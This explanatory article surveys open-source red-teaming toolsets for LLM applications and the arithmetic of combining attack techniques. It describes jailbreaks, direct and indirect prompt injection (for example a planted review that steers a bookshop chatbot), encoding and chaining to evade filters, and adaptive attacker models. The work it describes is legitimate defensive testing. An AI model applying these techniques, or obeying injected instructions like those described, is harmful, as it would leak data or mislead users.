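# Toolsets that combine attack techniques to test LLM applications, and how the number of combinations grows

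## What an attack toolset is and what it tests

An attack toolset is a software library that tests how a product that uses a large language model (LLM) responds to attempted misuse. The tester names a forbidden result, such as the disclosure of a customer's phone number. The software then writes prompts meant to produce that result, disguises them, sends them and scores the replies. Security specialists call this work red teaming. The best-known open-source toolsets include NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, and promptfoo. Each includes attack techniques that the tester can combine in different ways, so a few dozen techniques yield millions or billions of different tests. Nobody can run them all, and practitioners disagree about how much the untried ones matter.

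Demand for such testing is high. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, issued a new list for LLM applications in August 2026. Prompt injection, one of the attacks these tools automate, came first for the third year running. But recorded incidents remain fairly few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

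### Models and applications

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An LLM application is a product that combines a model with many other parts. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) shows the model at the centre of a loop, surrounded by the developer's instructions, stored or retrieved documents, tools the model can call, and protective filters.

Some weaknesses lie entirely in those surroundings. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* describes a small chatbot that a consultant at the security firm built with a deliberate flaw. The chatbot had tools to report the weather, fetch company documents and send e-mail. An administrator was allowed to use all three, and an ordinary user only the weather tool, but no code enforced this rule. The application put a note about the user's role in front of each message and relied on the model to act on it,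 so anyone who could persuade the model to break the rule could get the documents. Testing the model alone would have missed the problem, because without the application it has no company documents to leak. The obvious repair, a permission check in ordinary code, doesn't change the model. A toolset can test either a model or a whole application, and whichever the tester chooses is the target.

### Jailbreaks, injections and obfuscation

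A jailbreak is an attempt to get past a model's own safety training. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal how a certain detective novel ends. The model refuses when a reader asks for the ending outright, but it may reveal it when asked for a short stage scene in which the culprit confesses, because that request looks like creative writing.

Prompt injection targets the application. Most applications combine text from the developer, which the model should obey, with text from other sources, which it should only process, and the model receives both as one stream. In direct injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a bookshop's chatbot has instructions to discuss only books, but a customer types that the shop has changed its policy and now wants limericks about cheese, and the chatbot writes one. In indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in text that the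 application will read, and doesn't need to use the chatbot. If the bookshop's chatbot reads customer reviews before making recommendations, someone can post a review containing an instruction to recommend a particular cookbook, and a customer who asks for a thriller gets the cookbook. One such review can affect every customer whose question leads the chatbot to read it.

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, has insisted on distinguishing it from jailbreaking. Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text. Usage still varies. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* uses Willison's distinction, while OWASP's 2025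 list treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A single attack can easily be both, but the distinction is useful afterwards, when somebody has to decide whether to retrain a model or redesign a product.

Obfuscation changes the form of a request but keeps its meaning. The cheese request in Morse code is still a request for a limerick, but a filter that searches for the word "limerick" will miss it. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, points out that obfuscation can hide an instruction from different audiences. White text on a white page hides it from a human reader, deliberate misspelling hides it from a filter, and a paraphrase can get it past the model's own training. McHugh's broader complaint is that people still record injections as whole strings of text, whereas an exploit developer would describe a conventional software attack by listing its components.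 When an injection is recorded as components, a red-teamer can change one and keep the others fixed.

A technique is a reusable attack method, such as a role-play frame or a cipher. A technique that rewrites or re-encodes a prompt is a transform. A chain is a sequence of two or more transforms, each applied to the output of the one before. A variant is a fully specified attack that is ready to run. A toolset's attack space is the set of all variants it can express under its own rules.

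### One test from start to finish

OWASP's *AI security testing* gives a harmless example in which the tester asks the system for John's phone number, then searches the reply for any series of digits. The target could be a shop's support assistant with access to customer records, and the objective would be to get the number. The tester first asks for it without using an attack technique, because a result means little without this baseline, as Gupta (2026) stresses in *Jailbreaker*. If the assistant gives the number to anyone who asks, getting it with a technique doesn't show that the technique worked.

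If the application refuses the request, the tester picks a technique, such as claiming to be a colleague from the billing department, and may add a transform that translates the request into another language. The toolset then sends this variant to the application. OWASP advises sending it through the same entry point as real traffic, so that the product's filters can block it. For an indirect injection, the tester instead puts the text into a support ticket or document and lets the application retrieve it as it normally would.

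The target replies, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. Here the judge is a one-line rule about digits. It takes little compute, but it would count an order number as a success and miss a phone number spelled out in words. This is one reason toolsets also use trained classifiers or another language model as the judge, though these make mistakes too. If the assistant can use tools, the judge may need to inspect its actions rather than its reply. For example, an assistant fails the test if it declines the request in its reply but e-mails the customer file to a stranger. A check on the e-mail tool would catch this failure, but a scan of the reply would miss it.

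The attack described so far is static, meaning that the tester wrote its text before the target answered. In an adaptive attack, a second model, called the attacker, reads each refusal and revises the next attempt. Both kinds need much the same parts, but each tool has its own names for them. Promptfoo's "strategies", for example, include both adaptive attacks and simple transforms.

| Part of the test | garak | PyRIT | promptfoo |
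|---|---|---|---|
| Source of attack prompts | probe | dataset | plugin |
| Transform | buff | converter | strategy |
| Target | generator | target | target |
| Judge | detector | scorer | grader |

Testers usually report the results of many such tests as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. With five attempts at each of ten objectives, there are 50 attempts, and if the judge counts six as successful, the rate is 6/50, or 12%. If those six successes were spread over four objectives, then four of the ten objectives were achieved at least once, and someone could report 40% from the same data. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that published studies call both kinds of figure the attack success rate, often without saying which one they mean.

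### Why the same test can pass and then fail

The gap between 12% and 40% exists because a target may refuse a prompt four times and comply on the fifth. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so a reply that starts by complying tends to continue that way. If, after a certain prompt, 95% of the probability is on openings that lead to a refusal and 5% on openings that lead to compliance, about one run in twenty will succeed with the same prompt.

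Output can still vary when testers turn off random sampling and always take the most probable token. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can alter the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding errors are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes this effect and adds that a provider may put a new version of a model behind an old name without telling anyone. The application also adds variation when a search returns different documents, a database record changes, or a tool times out. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the random seed does not keep a web page the same.

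If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For the prompt with a 5% success rate, the chance of finding the weakness is 40% after ten runs and reaches 95% after 59. A single pass is therefore weak evidence of safety, and OWASP tells testers to repeat each test and report rates instead of a verdict.

The same formula can make an attack look stronger than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and sent each one, unaltered, to an older open model 50 times at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the prompts, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. The earlier study had reported 31% for the same model with one reply per prompt. The two figures come from different judges and settings, and many of the 160 prompts are innocuous, so neither is a good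 measure of danger. Still, most of the jailbreak methods in the earlier study had scored below 60% on that model with roughly 50 tries each, so resending the unaltered prompts would have looked like a strong technique.

Differences between small test runs can be due to chance. NVISO's chatbot passed 86.66% of its tests, after a manual correction, and 73.3% once promptfoo added an adaptive strategy. Those percentages fit runs of fifteen tests each, with two failures in the first and four in the second. The strategy may well have made the attacks more effective, but chance could also explain two extra failures.

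### From copied prompts to reusable parts

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand and shared them. A Reddit user posted the famous "Do Anything Now" template, and the website jailbreakchat.com collected many more before it went offline. In 2023 researchers began to automate the work. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces the development from those templates to programs that use one model to rewrite prompts for attacking another, and to GPTFuzzer, which mutates inputs with a fixed set of operators, an idea borrowed from software testing.

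In *garak*, the June 2024 paper that presented their tool, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues described testers who worked ad hoc, learned their methods mainly from Twitter and Discord, and relied on research code that needed heavy modification before it would run against a new target. They modelled the tool on Nmap, which scans computer networks, and Metasploit, a shared library of software exploits. They also argued that a fixed list of prompts becomes less trustworthy once it is public, because developers fix the problems it contains and scores keep rising while the list represents less and less of what attackers do.

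*PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, October 2024) describes how one-off scripts at Microsoft grew into a toolkit of interchangeable parts, also called PyRIT. By then, the company's red team had used the toolkit in more than 100 operations. Its many components include the old jailbreakchat.com templates.

Tools of 2026 add more record-keeping and stricter scoring. Gupta built Jailbreaker, which the security firm SpecterOps released in June, out of irritation with spreadsheets and screenshots. Testing ten prompts with twenty techniques takes 200 runs, each with a configuration to remember. In the same month, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used a tool called HackAgent and counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models, each from a different vendor, confirmed it. By that standard, even the strongest family of attacks succeeded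 on fewer than one in ten objectives. *Paper2Skill* (2026), which appeared in November, is about compiling jailbreak research into reusable evaluation skills. If that becomes routine, the number of available techniques will grow about as fast as the literature.

### Where practitioners disagree

Because attack techniques can be combined in so many ways, a tester has to decide how many combinations to run. Those who favour broad combination argue that testing techniques singly misses weaknesses that appear only when an attacker stacks several. Some of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), mostly made by experienced red-teamers, stack techniques in this way. Sceptics reply that most combinations add little. Bugnot and colleagues tried 132 ordered pairs of transforms and found that most did no better than the transforms used alone. Advocates of guided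 search think the number of possible combinations matters less than how skilfully someone chooses among them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report that one expert's selection produced far more universal jailbreaks (variants that work on most objectives in a domain) than a larger random draw from the same components.

Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 variants at random from a space of more than 100 million. If a target resists all 1,000, it is not obvious what that shows about the rest. It is also an open question whether anyone can rank the toolsets, because each has its own objectives, number of tries and judge.

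## How open-source tools combine techniques

Microsoft's documentation for PyRIT uses the harmless request "tell me how to cut down a tree" as an example. A tester can turn that request into many tests by combining techniques in four ways.

- Cross independent lists: pair every objective with every technique. Two requests, one about trees and one for a cocktail recipe, and three techniques make six tests.
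- Switch an optional addition on or off: put an earlier exchange in front of the request, in which the assistant has already agreed to help, or leave it out.
- Chain transforms in order: paraphrase the request, then put dashes between the letters of the result.
- Wrap a transform around each turn of a conversation: let an attacker model write every message in plain English, and add the dashes just before the message goes out.

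PyRIT and promptfoo support all four. The documentation for garak, Jailbreaker and DeepTeam (from the company Confident AI) covers only some of them. The rules change between releases, and those given here date from mid-2026, when PyRIT was at version 0.14.0 and DeepTeam at 1.0.9.

### Crossing lists of objectives and techniques

Promptfoo combines plugins and strategies to make the prompts it sends, according to its *Architecture*. A plugin generates prompts aimed at one kind of weakness, such as leaking personal data, and a strategy changes how those prompts reach the target. According to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, a strategy applies to every plugin's prompts by default, though the tester can restrict it to some plugins.

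Two plugins with five prompts each produce ten prompts. Encoding these in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, gives ten more, and rewriting them in leetspeak, which swaps letters for digits and symbols, gives another ten. The "basic" strategy keeps the ten originals, so there are thirty tests, or ninety if the tester asks for English, Spanish and French. The tester can also define "contexts", which are different states of the application, such as one with a customer logged in and one with an administrator. Each context gets its own tests and grading, because a reply that would be a leak to a customer may be proper for an administrator. Two contexts bring the total to 180 tests.

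PyRIT has the same structure under other names. Microsoft's *Common Scenario Parameters* separates the choice of attack techniques from the choice of objectives. According to Microsoft's guide to scenarios, a "scenario" runs each of its attacks against every objective. An example from an earlier release, in Microsoft's *Configuring Scenarios*, has two objectives and four entries in its attack list: the unaltered request, two single encodings, and one pair of transforms applied together. The run produces eight results. The pair takes up one entry, as a single encoding does, so a list of techniques can contain combinations the tester has already built.

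What counts as one technique depends partly on how developers group attacks. Microsoft's *Attack Techniques* defines a technique as a configured attack that a tester can pick by name, with the objective kept separate. Its catalogue lists eleven techniques, which use only seven attack algorithms. Four of the techniques use the same algorithm, which sends a prompt, and differ in the prepared material that goes with it. Another developer could have listed those four as one technique with four settings.

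Jailbreaker has the simplest arrangement, a grid with a row for each objective and a column for each technique. Fixed prompts, encodings and adaptive attacks are all in the same registry. Any loop or scoring method specific to a technique is part of that technique's code, so the grid can handle all techniques the same way. Gupta built it for operators who want to compare results without writing code for each assessment. It can also retry individual cells that failed. Each column tests one technique, so if role play and Base64 have separate columns, the grid doesn't test them together. A tester could presumably save the pair as a custom technique with its own column.

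In garak, objectives and techniques are harder to separate. A garak probe often contains both, along with a recommended detector. One probe in NVIDIA's *Configuring garak* combines an objective, obtaining a Windows 10 product key, with a technique, begging. A tester can switch the probe on or off, but somebody has to write a new probe to use begging for another objective. The encoding probes are a partial exception, because the configuration file has a setting for their payloads. Garak does cross probes with buffs, its name for transforms. The buffs that a tester selects produce altered versions of the probes' prompts. Later reference pages from NVIDIA list a module called "intents", so garak may be moving towards a separate list of objectives.

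DeepTeam combines vulnerabilities with attack methods. Confident AI's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework* lists more than 50 vulnerabilities, 22 single-turn attacks and five multi-turn ones. According to DeepTeam's *Attacks Introduction*, the tool has a model write a plain "baseline" attack for a vulnerability, then applies an attack method to it. The methods don't depend on the vulnerability, so in principle DeepTeam can apply any method to any baseline attack.

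### Optional additions and the baseline

Unlike entries in a list, optional additions let the tester use several at once, or none. One example, from Microsoft's *Attack Configuration*, is a prepended conversation, a set of messages that PyRIT places before the attack's first message. It can include a system prompt or a planted reply in which the assistant appears to have already agreed. The tester can add it to a plain or encoded request, and to a single message or a long conversation.

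Some additions are settings inside a transform. PyRIT's converter for Atbash, a cipher that swaps A for Z, B for Y and so on, has a switch, off by default, that adds a plain-language explanation of the cipher and a worked example. This switch probably matters a good deal, since without the explanation the target has to recognise the cipher by itself. Another converter, which writes prompts containing the codes that control text in a computer terminal, has six on/off switches, according to Microsoft's programming reference. Many others take numbers, such as the share of letters to capitalise or the length of an echo on a sound file. Two testers who report using "the echo converter" may therefore have sent quite different recordings.

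Promptfoo has optional "modifiers", which are instructions about tone, style or setting for the model that writes the prompts. Their values are free text, so nobody can list every possible value.

Other switches control only whether the tool also sends the unaltered request as a baseline. PyRIT includes it by default, as does promptfoo through its "basic" strategy. By default, garak drops the original prompts when a tester turns on a buff, but the tester can change a setting to keep them.

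Even an automatic baseline needs checking, because it may not use the same objectives as the attack it is compared with. The count of unique objectives in PyRIT's printed summary can reveal this. In an example from a development version, 0.12.1, Microsoft limits the dataset to two objectives and runs the baseline alongside Base64. The summary shows two results each for the baseline and Base64, but four unique objectives overall. The two runs therefore had no objective in common, and a difference between their results could have come from the objectives alone. In the older example with eight results, the summary correctly shows two unique objectives.

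### Chaining transforms

A tester using PyRIT lists converters in the order they should run. Microsoft's *Converters* demonstrates this with the tree sentence. A language model first paraphrases the request as a question about how to fell a tree. A second converter then inserts dashes, so the target would receive text beginning "C-a-n y-o-u e-x-p-l-a-i-n". If the order were reversed, the language model would have to paraphrase the dashed text. It might do so badly, or it might return an ordinary sentence without dashes, undoing the first step.

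Order matters for mechanical transforms too. ROT13, which moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, turns "tree" into "gerr", and Base64 turns that into "Z2Vycg==". Applying Base64 first and then ROT13 gives "qUWyMD==". But different chains can also produce the same test. ROT13 and writing the text backwards give the same result in either order, and applying ROT13 twice restores the original text.

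A converter can only follow another if it accepts what the other produces. Microsoft's list gives the input and output type of each of the 82 converters, and sorting them by type shows which routes are open:

| Prompt is now | Next step can produce | Number of converters |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 63 |
| Text | Image | 2 |
| Text | PDF or Word document | 2 |
| Text | Speech | 1 |
| Audio | Audio | 5 |
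| Audio | Text | 1 |
| Image | Image | 7 |
| Image | Video | 1 |

Converters can turn text into speech, add an echo and background noise, and then use a transcription service to turn the audio back into text. No converter in the list can turn an image back into text. A chain ends when it produces a document or video, because no converter in the list takes either as input. The target also limits which combinations work, since a chatbot that accepts only text can't receive an image.

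A chain can have matching types and still not make sense. For example, one PyRIT converter wraps encoded text in a request to decode it. Because the converter accepts any text, a tester could place it before the encoding step, and the encoder would then scramble the request too. A count of all the chains with matching types would include many such mistakes.

Promptfoo chains techniques through a strategy called layer, which has stricter rules than PyRIT. *Layer Strategy* allows at most one "agentic" step, promptfoo's term for an adaptive attack, which must come first. It also allows at most one step that turns the prompt into audio or an image, which must come last. Any number of text transforms can go in between. So a tester can combine a gradual escalation with speech, or stack three encodings, but can't run one adaptive attack inside another. The tester also can't add an effect to speech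 after creating it, as PyRIT allows, without writing custom code.

Promptfoo sends only the output of a layer's last step as a test. If a layer applies hexadecimal and then Base64, promptfoo sends the doubly encoded prompt but not the hexadecimal version. To tell whether the chain was worth building, the tester has to compare it with separate runs of hexadecimal and Base64. Promptfoo advises against using the same strategy both inside and outside a layer because it considers this redundant. That advice is reasonable for saving money in a routine scan, but someone studying combinations needs those extra runs.

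A layer can also send something other than what its name suggests. If a step fails, promptfoo logs the error, skips the step and continues with the rest, so a chain of three transforms may reach the target as a chain of two, with only the log recording the change. If the tester caps the number of characters in each message, promptfoo also drops any strategy output that exceeds the cap. Plain hexadecimal doubles the length of an English prompt and Base64 then adds a third, so a prompt of 120 characters grows to 320. With a cap of 280, the original would stay in the run but the double encoding would be dropped, and the tester would notice only by comparing the number of tests planned with the number sent.

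The same chain can produce different text each time it runs. PyRIT's paraphraser relies on a language model, and other converters choose letters, fonts or languages at random. DeepTeam distinguishes encodings, which always give the same output, from "one-shot" attacks, in which a model rewrites the prompt. If that model refuses, DeepTeam can retry up to five times. To repeat a test exactly, a tester needs the text that the target received as well as the list of steps. PyRIT prints both the original and the converted prompt in its results, which gives the tester that text.

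It is less clear whether garak chains techniques. A buff takes a list of prompts and returns a list of derived ones, as NVIDIA's *garak.buffs.base* describes, and may produce several versions of each prompt. The paraphrasing buff in NVIDIA's *garak.buffs.paraphrase* uses a small model that can run without a graphics processor. A tester can name several buffs at once, but NVIDIA's configuration guide doesn't specify whether the second buff works on the output of the first or on the original prompts. With a paraphrasing buff and an encoding buff, the first reading gives encoded paraphrases, and the second gives some paraphrases and some encoded originals. Anyone reporting a garak run with several buffs would need to check the recorded prompts before describing it as a test of combinations.

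### Wrapping a transform around a conversation

In a multi-turn attack, the tool sends a series of messages in one conversation. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* covers both adaptive attacks and attacks with a fixed script. Both kinds accept converters, which PyRIT applies to every message before sending it to the target, without changing the attack's logic.

An attacker model that works in English can run an adaptive attack in French by using converters to translate the conversation. A request converter translates the attacker's message into French, and a response converter translates the target's French reply back into English. The judge then scores the translated reply, and the attacker writes its next message. Microsoft demonstrates the translation part with a single question. The target receives "Quelle est la capitale de la France ?" and answers in French, and the tester sees an English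 sentence about Paris. garak's buffs have a comparable hook, called untransform, for processing after the reply.

Each turn of this attack takes five model calls if the judge is also a language model, so a ten-turn conversation takes fifty. Only one call per turn goes to the target. Using a mechanical cipher instead of translation saves two calls per turn, but the target may then answer in the cipher, so the tester needs a decoder or a judge that can read it.

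This also explains promptfoo's rule that the agentic step comes first. If a tester puts Base64 before an adaptive attack, promptfoo encodes the objective once, and the attacker model starts with a string of letters and digits instead of a readable goal. Promptfoo warns that this corrupts the goal and is rarely useful. If Base64 comes after the adaptive attack, the attacker model has a readable goal, and the software encodes each message it writes. PyRIT gets the same result because its configuration defines a composite as one attack and a list of converters.

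Promptfoo wraps single-message attacks as well. Some of its agentic strategies hold a conversation, while others make repeated independent attempts, and the layer converts each turn or attempt. For speech, Promptfoo passes the current message to the tester's code as audio but the earlier conversation as text. With Promptfoo's example code, the target therefore receives the fifth turn of a spoken attack as four written exchanges followed by one audio clip. A real caller would have spoken all five messages, so a product that handles speech and text differently might respond differently to a real caller than to the test.

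DeepTeam can also apply a single-turn method, such as role play, at each step of a multi-turn attack. It recommends this for chatbots with access to outside resources.

### Which tool supports which operation

| Tool | Crossing lists | Optional additions | Chaining in order | Wrapping each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | Objectives × techniques | Earlier conversation; switches inside converters | Yes, where input and output types match | Yes, for prompts and replies |
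| promptfoo | Plugins × strategies × languages × contexts | Modifiers for tone, style and setting | Yes, through layer and its ordering rules | Yes, if the layer starts with an agentic step |
| garak | Probes × buffs | Buffs, off by default | Not specified | Not specified |
| DeepTeam | Vulnerabilities × attacks | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, single-turn methods inside multi-turn attacks |
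| Jailbreaker | Objectives × techniques | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

"Not specified" means that the documentation describes no such option, though the operation may still be possible. All five tools are open source, and a programmer can put a chain of ten transforms inside a new garak probe or a custom Jailbreaker technique. The tool would treat the chain as one item, so a count based on the tool's own lists would miss the other nine steps. Published toolsets such as h4rm3l, which represents attacks as small programs, make the chain itself the basic unit.

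### What a default run contains

The operations in the table determine which attacks a tester could build with a tool. By default, a tool sends a much smaller set of attacks, often with few combinations.

garak selects all its active probes and no buffs, as NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak* confirms. It sends each prompt five times. For probes that can produce as many prompts as the tester likes, it aims for no more than 256. So a default garak run can be long and still include no buffs at all, though a probe may have a combination written into it.

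PyRIT's standard red-teaming scenario draws four objectives at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, so two people running the same defaults may test different objectives. In the earlier release, the default attacks were those tagged "easy", which are single transforms such as Base64. Testers have to request composite attacks, which combine techniques.

By default, promptfoo writes five tests per plugin and applies three strategies. One of them, "composite jailbreaks", chains several techniques from research papers. The tester doesn't choose the techniques in that chain, and further layers are included only if the tester adds them.

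DeepTeam picks attack methods at random for each type of vulnerability. With more than 50 vulnerabilities and 27 methods, a full grid would have well over a thousand pairs before any turn-level additions, and sampling avoids running most of them. However, a vulnerability may pass because it was not tested with the method that would have exposed it. For testers who want the full grid, Confident AI documents a setting for its hosted frameworks that runs every vulnerability type and every attack method in the framework.

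Promptfoo tells users that layering usually makes the number of tests grow only linearly. This is consistent with there being millions of possible combinations, because a tool can express more combinations than it runs. If the plugins have generated 50 prompts, a layer with two steps turns them into 50 new tests. A layer with five steps also produces 50, because each step rewrites the same prompts and Promptfoo keeps only the final version. Ten layers produce 500 tests. The exceptions are steps or settings that multiply prompts, such as a list of languages.

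Promptfoo counts only the layers that a tester has written down, so its count grows by one with each layer added. The number of possible layers grows far faster, since every new transform can go into many positions in many different chains. A configuration file with ten layers takes few resources to run and is easy to read, but it covers only the ten that somebody chose.

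## How the number of combinations grows

With twenty techniques, a tester can produce a hundred variants or more than a million, depending on the rules for combining them. A few counting rules let readers check the totals that developers quote for their toolsets and see why adding a tenth more techniques can increase the number of combinations by a third, or double it.

### The counting rules

When a tester picks one item from each of several lists, the number of variants is the product of the lists' lengths. Five role-play frames and four languages give 5 × 4 = 20 variants, because every frame can go with every language. Adding three tones of voice brings the total to 60. If the tester can also leave the tone unchanged, "none" counts as a fourth entry and the total is 80.

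Each optional addition can be on or off, so it doubles the total number of combinations. Adding *m* of them multiplies the total by 2^*m*, which is 1,024 for ten additions and 1,048,576 for twenty.

Order matters in a chain. If the tester can use a transform more than once, any of the *n* transforms can fill each of the chain's *k* positions, which gives *n*^*k* chains. Without repetition, there are *n* choices for the first position, *n* − 1 for the second, and so on, which gives *n*!/(*n* − *k*)! chains, where *n*! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. With 20 transforms, there are 8,000 chains of three with repetition and 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 without. If a toolset allows chains of several lengths, the total is the sum of the counts for each length.

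Many techniques also have settings. A Caesar cipher, for example, moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and 25 shifts change the text. It therefore counts as 25 entries in a list of techniques. As an optional addition, it multiplies the total by 26 instead of 2, because it can be off or use any of the 25 shifts. With free-text settings, such as promptfoo's modifiers, the total has no practical limit.

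If a tester could choose a transform separately for each turn of a conversation, the number of possible sequences would grow exponentially with the number of turns. With 63 transforms and five turns, there would be 63^5, or about 992 million. PyRIT applies the same converters to every message, so a longer conversation doesn't create more choices of converter.

These formulas count configurations rather than prompts. An adaptive attack with a given attacker model and settings counts as one variant, even though it may produce a different conversation each time it runs.

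The rules grow at very different rates when the number of techniques doubles:

| Rule | Formula | 20 techniques | 40 techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from each of two equal lists | (*n*/2)^2 | 100 | 400 |
| Chain of three, no repetition | *n*!/(*n* − 3)! | 6,840 | 59,280 |
| Chain of three, with repetition | *n*^3 | 8,000 | 64,000 |
| Every technique on or off | 2^*n* | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion |

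Optional additions soon produce more combinations than lists or short chains, and only long chains make the number grow faster. Twenty transforms, each used once, can be arranged in 20! orders, which is about 2.4 quintillion. The size of an attack space therefore depends mainly on how many additions a tester can stack and how long the chains can be, and less on the length of the catalogue.

### Counting PyRIT's chains

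In PyRIT 0.14.0, 63 of the 82 converters take text and return text. If a chain can have up to three of them and none appears twice, the count is:

- one converter: 63
- two converters: 63 × 62 = 3,906
- three converters: 63 × 62 × 61 = 238,266

The total is 242,235 chains, more than 98% of which have three steps. Allowing a fourth step raises the total to 14.5 million, and a fifth raises it to 858 million. A claim that PyRIT can express "thousands", "millions" or "hundreds of millions" of chains could therefore be correct, depending on the maximum length. If order made no difference, the same converters would form only 41,727 groups of one to three.

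The other 19 converters, which handle sound, images, video and documents, raise the number of chains by only 9% over text converters alone, to 263,683. This count includes only chains that can start with a text prompt and have matching input and output types throughout. Without those restrictions, there would be 82 + 82 × 81 + 82 × 81 × 80 = 538,084 chains, about twice as many.

Settings have a larger effect. Microsoft demonstrates one converter that capitalises a chosen percentage of letters and another that translates text into a chosen language. Suppose a tester allows four percentages, 20 languages and the 25 shifts of the Caesar cipher, and treats the other 60 text converters as having one setting each. Including the settings for these three converters roughly quadruples the number of chains with up to three steps, from 242,235 to 993,389. Some of the new chains produce identical text,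 since one of the Caesar shifts, for instance, is the same as ROT13, which has its own converter.

An earlier list from Microsoft had 57 text converters, which form 178,809 chains under the same rules. Since then, PyRIT's developers have added seven text converters, three of them for Arabic script or Arabic written in Latin letters, and dropped one that asked a person to review each prompt. These changes lengthened the list by 11% and increased the number of chains by 35%. Most chains have three steps, so the total rises roughly with the cube of the list's length.

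### From 67 components to billions of variants

At FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, Timm and colleagues built their attack space from 67 components. Each is a transform, a core strategy, an augmentation or a follow-up. A core strategy carries the forbidden request, for example as a gap in a document that the model has to complete. An augmentation supports the request without containing it, for example by giving the model a persona. A follow-up is a fixed message that the tester sends after the target's first reply.

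Each variant has one core strategy, any selection of augmentations, at most one transform and at most one follow-up. Without further restrictions, the number of variants is 23 × 2^21 × 18 × 7 = 6,077,546,496, or about 6.1 billion. The last two factors are 18 and 7, instead of 17 and 6, because a variant can omit the transform, the follow-up or both.

| Component | Number | Factor in the product | Effect of adding one more |
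|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategies | 23 | 23 | 4% more variants |
| Augmentations | 21 | 2,097,152 | 100% more |
| Transforms | 17 | 18 | 6% more |
| Follow-ups | 6 | 7 | 14% more |

The augmentations account for most of the total. Writing another persona doubles the number of combinations, while a new core strategy adds 4%, though it may take far more thought to invent.

Timm and colleagues report a smaller total, "over 10^8" valid variants in one passage and "hundreds of millions" in another, without giving the exact sum. Validity rules exclude some combinations, and if the total is in the hundreds of millions, those rules remove at least five-sixths of the plain product. Excluding only a few augmentations would be enough. If three of the 21 were unusable in every variant, the total would fall to 760 million, and if five were, it would fall to 190 million. The real rules probably work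 differently, perhaps by barring certain augmentations from certain core strategies.

The limit of one transform also greatly reduces the number of combinations. Allowing ordered pairs of different transforms as well would raise the number of choices from 18 to 1 + 17 + 17 × 16 = 290, and the plain product to about 98 billion. Timm and colleagues ruled out such pairs because chained transforms tend to produce prompts that the model can't parse.

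About four-fifths of the 6.1 billion variants have between eight and thirteen augmentations. Only 4.5 million, or 0.07%, have three or fewer, and those are probably closer to what a person would write by hand. A tester who thinks three augmentations are enough has far fewer variants to consider.

Counting settings could raise the total further. The plain product gives each component one setting, but Timm and colleagues' variants also differ in details such as whether they present structured data as JSON, YAML or XML. If one augmentation had three formats, it could be left out or used in any of the three, so its factor would rise from 2 to 4 and the total would double.

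### Taxonomies with several axes

Some catalogues classify attacks without supplying software to run them. One is the Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy, by the security specialist Jason Haddix. Executive Offense's *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy v1.5* introduces its four axes. Intents are the attacker's goals, techniques are ways of manipulating the model, evasions are ways of getting past filters, and inputs are the places where the attack enters the system. Choosing one entry from each axis gives an outline of an attack.

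According to Executive Offense's *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy 1.6.1*, the taxonomy has grown from 107 entries to 172. The announcement lists 41 new techniques, 12 evasions and 9 intents, which leaves three new inputs if no entries were removed. It doesn't give totals for these four axes, but the overall totals limit how many combinations are possible with one entry from each. The product of four numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are as equal as possible, so 107 entries allow at most 27 × 27 × 27 × 26 = 511,758 combinations, and 172 allow at most 43^4 = 3,418,801. A 61% increase in entries therefore made the maximum almost seven times as large.

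The true number is probably well below that ceiling, because the axes have different numbers of entries. One of the new techniques is numbered 70. If Haddix numbered the techniques without gaps, there are at least 70 of them, and the other three axes share at most 102 entries. The ceiling then falls to 70 × 34^3, or about 2.75 million.

OWASP's *Prompt Injection Testing*, which is based on an unspecified version of the taxonomy, lists 13 intents, 18 techniques and 20 evasions. That gives 4,680 combinations before the tester chooses an input. If the 1.6.1 additions were added to these shorter lists, there would be 22 × 59 × 32 = 41,536 combinations, almost nine times as many. OWASP tells testers to combine the lists but also to set priorities, so few would test every combination. It tells them to begin with the most harmful intents, then test indirect routes into the application, and try evasions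 where a defence has blocked a direct attempt.

Many cells in such a grid make no sense for a particular target. Haddix marks entries as direct, indirect or both, and flags attacks that need access to a model's internals. A tester who can reach a product only through its chat window can leave those out. But each remaining cell is a class of attacks that may contain any number of variants. The number of cells can therefore be higher than the number of sensible pairings and still be far lower than the number of possible prompts.

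### Why scorers don't add attacks

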